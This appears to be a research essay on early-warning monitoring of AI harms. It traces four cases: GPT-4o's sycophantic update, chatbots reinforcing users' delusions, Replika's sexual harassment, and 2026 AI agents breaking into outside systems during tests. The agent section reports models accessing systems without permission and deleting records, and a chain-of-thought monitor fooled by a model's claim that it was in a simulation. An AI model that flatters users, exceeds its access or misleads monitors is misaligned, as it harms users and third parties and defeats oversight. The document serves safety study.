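The successes have a few things in common, including a narrow target, though no study varied these factors one at a time. Bird flu monitors and Indonesia's pneumonia reports involved a specific illness, while WEB-RADR looked for any side effect of 75 drugs. Some AI harms can be defined just as narrowly, such as a coding agent deleting files that its user wanted to keep. The Reddit study's 47 subcategories are closer to WEB-RADR's task, and nobody can write a narrow definition for a harm that hasn't been described yet. A sensible compromise would be to run many narrow searches, each with its own case definition, and have someone read a sample of whatever fits none of them.

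Early warning also depended on reports from people close to the event. ProMED had local experts in its network, and HealthMap detected outbreaks earlier where it had more reports. For AI, the people closest to the event are those who use a product heavily. Software developers fill this role well, because many of them run agents all day and post about failures within hours. People whose benefits or job applications were rejected by an algorithm mostly don't, because they may never learn that one was involved. A monitor could recruit its own observers, such as pharmacists, teachers and benefits advisers, who would hear about harms that never reach Reddit.

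Having enough human reviewers is the easiest condition to meet. The eight Korean staff handled about 19 signals a day, and GPHIN had 11 analysts for the roughly 3,500 articles a day that its software passed on. The Loss of Control Observatory's model scored 895 posts at 5 or more in five months, or about six a day, so one person could read them all. Coverage outside office hours matters too. GPHIN's analysts work until midnight on Fridays and start again at 2 pm on Sundays, so a signal that arrives in between can wait up to 38 hours, which is long enough for an AI update to reach every user.

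The condition AI harms are furthest from meeting is an independent standard to check warnings against. Researchers know that the flu alerts were mostly late only because they could compare them with FluNet, and without the CDC's figures Google Flu Trends might have kept its reputation. Even the Welsh tweet study, with its four-week gap, had doctors' consultations to compare with. FluNet includes only people who sought care, and it worked poorly in Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam, where laboratories confirmed few cases. For most AI harms, the nearest equivalent to FluNet is a company's private logs. Self-driving cars are an exception because US rules require crash reports. Researchers could compare the dates of those reports with the first posts and news articles about the same crashes to measure recall and lead time.

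## Four AI harms traced from first sign to official action

For most AI harms, nobody has published a record to check a monitor against. A rougher method is to take well-documented harms and search backwards for the earliest dated sign of each. Lead time normally runs from that sign to the first official report, but any formal incident reports on the four cases below are probably confidential, so the end point here is the provider's first public acknowledgement or the first step by a public body.

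### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users typed. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The company withdrew the update within days.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, and complaints about fawning follow |
| 18 April | An X user calls ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met" |
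| 21 April | Press coverage of the complaints has begun |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the new update |
| 27 April | Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledges the problem on X, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first full statement |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer review of what it missed |

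The complaints began before the notorious update. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* traces them to the March version and mentions Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. The 18 April post appears in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. Ars Technica had covered the complaints by 21 April, the date of Creative Collaboration's repost of its article, *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025).

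Some posts from the following weekend were more worrying. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of a user for deciding to come off medication. But many people were testing the chatbot to see how far it would go. VentureBeat (2025) quotes a similar message about stopping medication, which a commentary account had written as an example prompt. A monitor would have found many posts showing that the model flattered people but far fewer showing that anyone had been harmed.

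OpenAI's tests had given mixed results, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it released the new version.

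The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured users' approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that was too agreeable.

OpenAI wrote in its review that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

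An outside monitor could have detected the problem about two days before Altman acknowledged it, counting from the end of the rollout on 25 April. OpenAI was reading user feedback during those two days, so the monitor would have added little. An alarm rule such as C2, if restarted at the release, would still have been collecting its baseline when the rollback finished.

The lead is nine days measured from the post of 18 April, and at least six measured from the Ars Technica article. A monitor could have been more useful before the launch, when a count of complaints since 27 March might have led OpenAI to take its testers more seriously. The count might also have changed the remedy. OpenAI rolled back to the March version, but Altman had said in the post that BGR reproduces that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them.

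AIID would have given no warning, because none of the 77 incidents it added in April and May 2025 (numbers 1008 to 1084) concerns the flattery. Atherton calls the database "a lagging indicator" in the roundup for those months. No regulator is known to have acted on the update itself.

### Chatbots that reinforced delusions

A more serious harm was emerging in the same months. Some people who spent long hours with ChatGPT came to believe that they had contacted spirits, were living in a simulation or had a mission to save the world.

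| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Altman and other OpenAI leaders receive a wave of strange emails from users; a mother in Utah complains to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about her son |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" |
| June 2025 | Futurism and *The New York Times* publish investigations; AIID adds an entry that month or in July |
| 8 August 2025 | AIM has an entry by this date |
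| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in April, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The FTC orders OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots, especially for children |
| November 2025 | Seven more families sue OpenAI |

The earliest dated reports were private emails. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they came from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, OpenAI had no case definition for this harm. Its investigations team searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

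The FTC complaints became public only because a news site asked for them. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT from about a year and published eight that mostly concern mental distress. Five date from February to April 2025, before the *Rolling Stone* article:

- The Utah mother wrote in March that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication.
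- In April, a user in Virginia described going without sleep for more than 24 hours after the chatbot's stories convinced them that someone wanted to kill them.
- A user in Washington reported losing their sense of reality after a 57-minute conversation in April.
- The other two fit the harm less well. One concerns false promises that human help was on its way, and the other an alleged admission by ChatGPT that it was dangerous.

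The remaining three came in June and July, when the people who filed them could have read about similar cases. So only the first three are good evidence that people reported delusions independently of national coverage, and Gizmodo could not verify any of them. If the 93 complaints arrived at an even rate, the FTC received about 16 in March and April. Anyone reading those 16 together could easily have noticed that three were about delusions, but the rest included complaints about trouble cancelling subscriptions and bad advice on feeding a puppy.

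The lead time here depends on whether a consumer complaint to the FTC counts as a report under an official scheme. If it does, the authorities had one in March, at least a month before the press coverage. The delay was in connecting the complaints and acting on them.

The public posts were harder to interpret because people with delusions seldom report having them. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) describes social media filling with rambling posts about godlike beings inside ChatGPT and new theories of physics, some of them on OpenAI's own forums. A classifier trained to find complaints would probably discard such posts, because the people writing them were delighted with the product. A monitor would have had to treat the posts as symptoms of delusion. It could also have tracked what moderators were banning, since one AI subreddit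 had already banned these posts.

Relatives were the most reliable witnesses, which is another reason to count harms that people witness as well as those they suffer. But they had trouble reaching OpenAI. The Utah mother told the FTC she could not find a contact number, and another mother told Futurism she had written to the company through the app and received no reply.

Coverage then brought in many more cases. Futurism received a growing number of similar accounts while it was still reporting the story, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually counted nearly 50 mental health crises, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. A monitor should file such accounts by event date, but the date in a database may not be the event date. *Incident 1106* in the AI Incident Database is dated 13 June 2025, which a list of coverage by thepapersnail gives as the date of the *New York Times* investigation.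 But the entry covers cases from March onwards, including that of Alexander Taylor, whom police reportedly killed in April.

AIM's entries also mix single cases with broader evidence. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) concerns one person. Four days later, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) recorded a San Francisco psychiatrist's account of at least 12 hospitalised patients. A clinician's report is stronger evidence than a social media post because the clinician has examined the patients, but 12 cases don't show how common the harm is. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) logs research on nearly 400,000 messages from only 19 users as one more incident.

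How much early warning public posts could have given depends on what counts as OpenAI's first acknowledgement. In its review of 2 May 2025, OpenAI already listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks of a flattering model, and measured against that date the posts gave little or no warning. Its first known response to questions about delusions was a short statement to Futurism in June, at least a few weeks after the posts had become common enough for *Rolling Stone* to write about them. The FTC's September order came about four months after the *Rolling Stone* article and six months after the Utah complaint.

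Almost everyone Futurism had heard about in June 2025 was using ChatGPT, but later lawsuits involved other products too. In February 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his son into a delusional world and coached him through suicide, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund. A monitor that searched only for "ChatGPT" would have missed such cases.

### Sexual harassment by Replika

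Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend, has the longest gap between complaint and action. In 2025, researchers at Drexel University published an analysis of 35,105 negative reviews of the app from Google's Play Store. About 800, or 2.3%, described sexual harassment by the chatbot, such as unwanted advances that continued after the user told it to stop. The university dated the earliest of these complaints to 2017, when the app appeared in the store.

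The technology site Motherboard reported the harassment on 12 January 2023. Three weeks later, on 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and vulnerable people, and mentioned app-store reviews in which users had flagged sexual content. The company restricted erotic conversations that month, which distressed many users who had wanted them.

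A person reading the app's negative reviews would probably have recognised the problem well before January 2023, because a review that describes harassment needs little interpretation. Counting from the 2017 complaint would put a review monitor more than five years ahead of both the press and the regulator, but that is too generous, since one complaint might have looked like an isolated glitch. The 800 reviews spread over the years since then come to only two or three a week, and without monthly counts nobody can say when an alarm rule would have detected a rise.

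App reviews have some advantages over posts on X or Reddit. Each one names the product and has a date, and the reviewer has usually used the app. But the Drexel researchers started from negative reviews, so they would have missed a four-star review that mentioned an unwanted advance.

OpenAI, which once supplied Replika's language model, had also noticed warning signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety and policy staff took a closer look at the app in 2020. Sexually charged exchanges were common, and some staff worried about users who were becoming dependent on their companions. One employee, Gretchen Krueger, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

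OpenAI's staff were worried about dependence and emotional manipulation, though, which are different harms from harassment. Many Replika users wanted sexual conversations, and some complained when the company began charging for them. A keyword search for sexual terms would have returned their posts along with those of people who wanted the chatbot to stop. The case definition would have needed to require that the user either had not asked for the behaviour or had objected to it.

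### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. This was the most serious of the four harms, and social media posts gave no warning of it.

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review | After August |
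| Three incidents with other Claude models | From April | Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July, with planning in early May | Hugging Face's own defences detected the intruder | 16 July |
| Agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | By early August | The target's human maintainer recognised the attempt and refused it | 4 August |

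In one of the Claude incidents, according to Anthropic, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems and gave it access to a security company's database. In another, a model downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Hugging Face could report the intrusion because it was monitoring its own systems, largely with AI tools. IST reports that Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face first disclosed it. During those five days, a monitor that read companies' security notices could have asked every large AI developer whether the agent was theirs. In August, OpenAI said that its agents had worked together to plan the hack in early May, so its own records contained signs of it about ten weeks before Hugging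 Face's disclosure.

Public bodies acted quickly once the case was known. By 6 August a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. The number of reports about agents on X also rose in July, but most described unrelated and much smaller problems.

No outside report alerted Anthropic to its own cases. It searched its files after the Hugging Face disclosure and found incidents that had been there for up to three months. The January case took about seven months to find because Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts only when assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator.

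Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. With only four cases, the search's true recall could be as low as about 40% (the lower bound of an exact 95% confidence interval). Finding these four was also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

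The company's experiments with other monitors give more reason for caution. A monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes down while it works would have missed the most serious incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's first public account established that the break-ins had happened, but the company had made a similar mistake in explaining them. It attributed them to the models' belief that the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong, after finding that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real.

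Social media posts could not have replaced any of this. An organisation may not notice an intruder, and if it does, nothing labels the break-in as the work of an AI model. Targets that investigate can still be valuable sources. For example, incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database rests on a report by the research organisation Epoch AI that agents had tried to exploit its website during another company's safety test.

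### Why known harms make monitors look good

The four cases are a biased sample because they became well known. Searching backward from a known harm will nearly always turn up an early complaint, as it does with drugs already known to be dangerous. Nobody reconstructs timelines for the thousands of complaints that led to nothing.

Suppose that 20 new AI harms emerge in a year and four become famous. A monitor raises 200 alarms in that time, with these invented results:

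| | All new harms | Famous harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 20 | 4 |
| Detected early | 8 | 3 |
| Recall | 40% | 75% |

The monitor does better on the four famous harms because public posts helped make them famous. Only 8 of its 200 alarms were correct, a precision of 4%, but a researcher who studies only those four harms never sees the 192 false alarms.

Hindsight also affects the choice of a first sign. The delusion timeline could start with the Utah complaint in March 2025, or equally in 2023, when, as Futurism notes, the psychiatric researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. The earlier start would extend the apparent lead by well over a year without making any monitor better. Researchers have proposed many ways in which chatbots could harm people, and in 2023 nobody knew which of them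 would matter.

Later investigations also tend to uncover earlier signs. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The review three days later disclosed the testers' doubts, and the *New York Times* investigation seven months later revealed the Slack channel. Harms that attract lawsuits and reporters will therefore seem to have had earlier warnings than harms that nobody investigates.

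### A test with the alarms recorded first

A fair test would run forwards. Freezing the software and logging every alert, which the Reddit pipeline would also need, is only the start, because someone must later decide which alarms were right. The full procedure could look like this:

1. **Lodge the monitor with an outsider.** The team deposits its sources, search terms, models and alarm rules with an independent body before the start date. Any later change starts a new test.
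2. **Define success.** The team states what will confirm a new harm, for instance a finding by a court or regulator, or company logs showing that at least ten people were affected. It also sets a deadline of, say, 12 months after each alarm.
3. **Record each alarm as a prediction.** An entry names the product, the suspected harm and the people at risk, so that nobody can stretch a vague warning to fit a later event.
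4. **Build a separate list of harms.** A second team, which can't see the alarms, looks for new harms in court filings, clinics, company logs and complaints to regulators. This list is needed to measure recall.
5. **Judge the alarms alongside decoys.** Reviewers also receive topics that people complained about but that triggered no alarm, without knowing which are which. If the decoys prove real just as often, the alarm rule adds nothing.
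6. **Compare with a cheap rival.** One person could read Reddit and technology news for half an hour a day and keep a similar log. In April 2025 that person might well have seen the Ars Technica article about flattery, with no software at all.

The results would still be rough after a year. If ten of 100 alarms proved real, precision would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 18%. If the second team found 20 new harms and the monitor had caught 12 of them, estimated recall would be 60%, but true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Several groups watching different platforms under the same rules could narrow these ranges by pooling their results.

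A monitor that works can also make its own accuracy harder to measure. Suppose it warns a provider about the painkiller error, and the provider corrects the chatbot that afternoon, before anyone falls ill. A reviewer a year later may record a false alarm. It would be wrong to prevent this by keeping alarms secret, because that would mean withholding evidence that people are in danger. Reviewers could instead check the provider's logs, which can show whether the fault existed even if nobody was hurt. Publishing an alarm can cause the opposite error, because it may prompt enough new posts to make a false alarm look correct. Only evidence that does not depend on that publicity should count in the alarm's favour.

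### Harms that leave no posts

Even a monitor that passed this test would miss harms whose victims can't tell that AI was involved. Biased screening is the clearest example.

Suppose an employer uses software to choose applicants for interviews. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, it selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
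| Selected | 300 | 200 |
| Rejected | 700 | 800 |
| Extra rejections compared with the men's rate | – | 100 |

Because of the software, 100 of the 800 rejected women missed an interview they would have been given at the men's rate. All 800 receive the same email, and each has, on average, a one in eight chance of being among the 100. A rejected woman does not know how the men fared and may not know that the employer used software. She might post about a frustrating job search, but no classifier could distinguish her post from millions of similar ones. Her reporting propensity for this harm is close to zero, so the recorded count stays near zero however biased the software is.

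Telling applicants that software screened them would help only a little, because they still wouldn't know whether it was unfair. Detecting bias requires comparing results between groups, and the employer holds those records. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, a gap of ten percentage points is about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 of each, the same gap is only 1.6 standard errors, so a small employer might not be able to detect the bias in its own records. A regulator could combine records from many employers that use the same product, or test the software with matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

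In its roundup for May 2024, the AI Incident Database (2024) lists an algorithm at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that reportedly prioritised men over women. The algorithm helps identify veterans at risk of suicide for extra support. A woman it passes over hears nothing, but this kind of harm can become public when someone examines the system instead of waiting for complaints. According to the roundup, the case received less coverage than Scarlett Johansson's complaint that OpenAI had used a voice like hers.

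Harms in medicine can be missed in a similar way. When software misreads a scan, the patient learns months later that a tumour has grown, and may never hear that software read the scan first. Atherton calls harms that get little coverage "structurally invisible", but these medical harms are hidden even from the people they affect, so monitoring social media more thoroughly would not reveal them.

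A monitor should therefore not treat a lack of reports as good news. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the main problems with raw incident counts. They recommend giving no estimate when the highest figure experts find plausible for a harm is more than 100 times the lowest. For biased screening, a dashboard built on posts and news should usually show "unknown" instead of zero.
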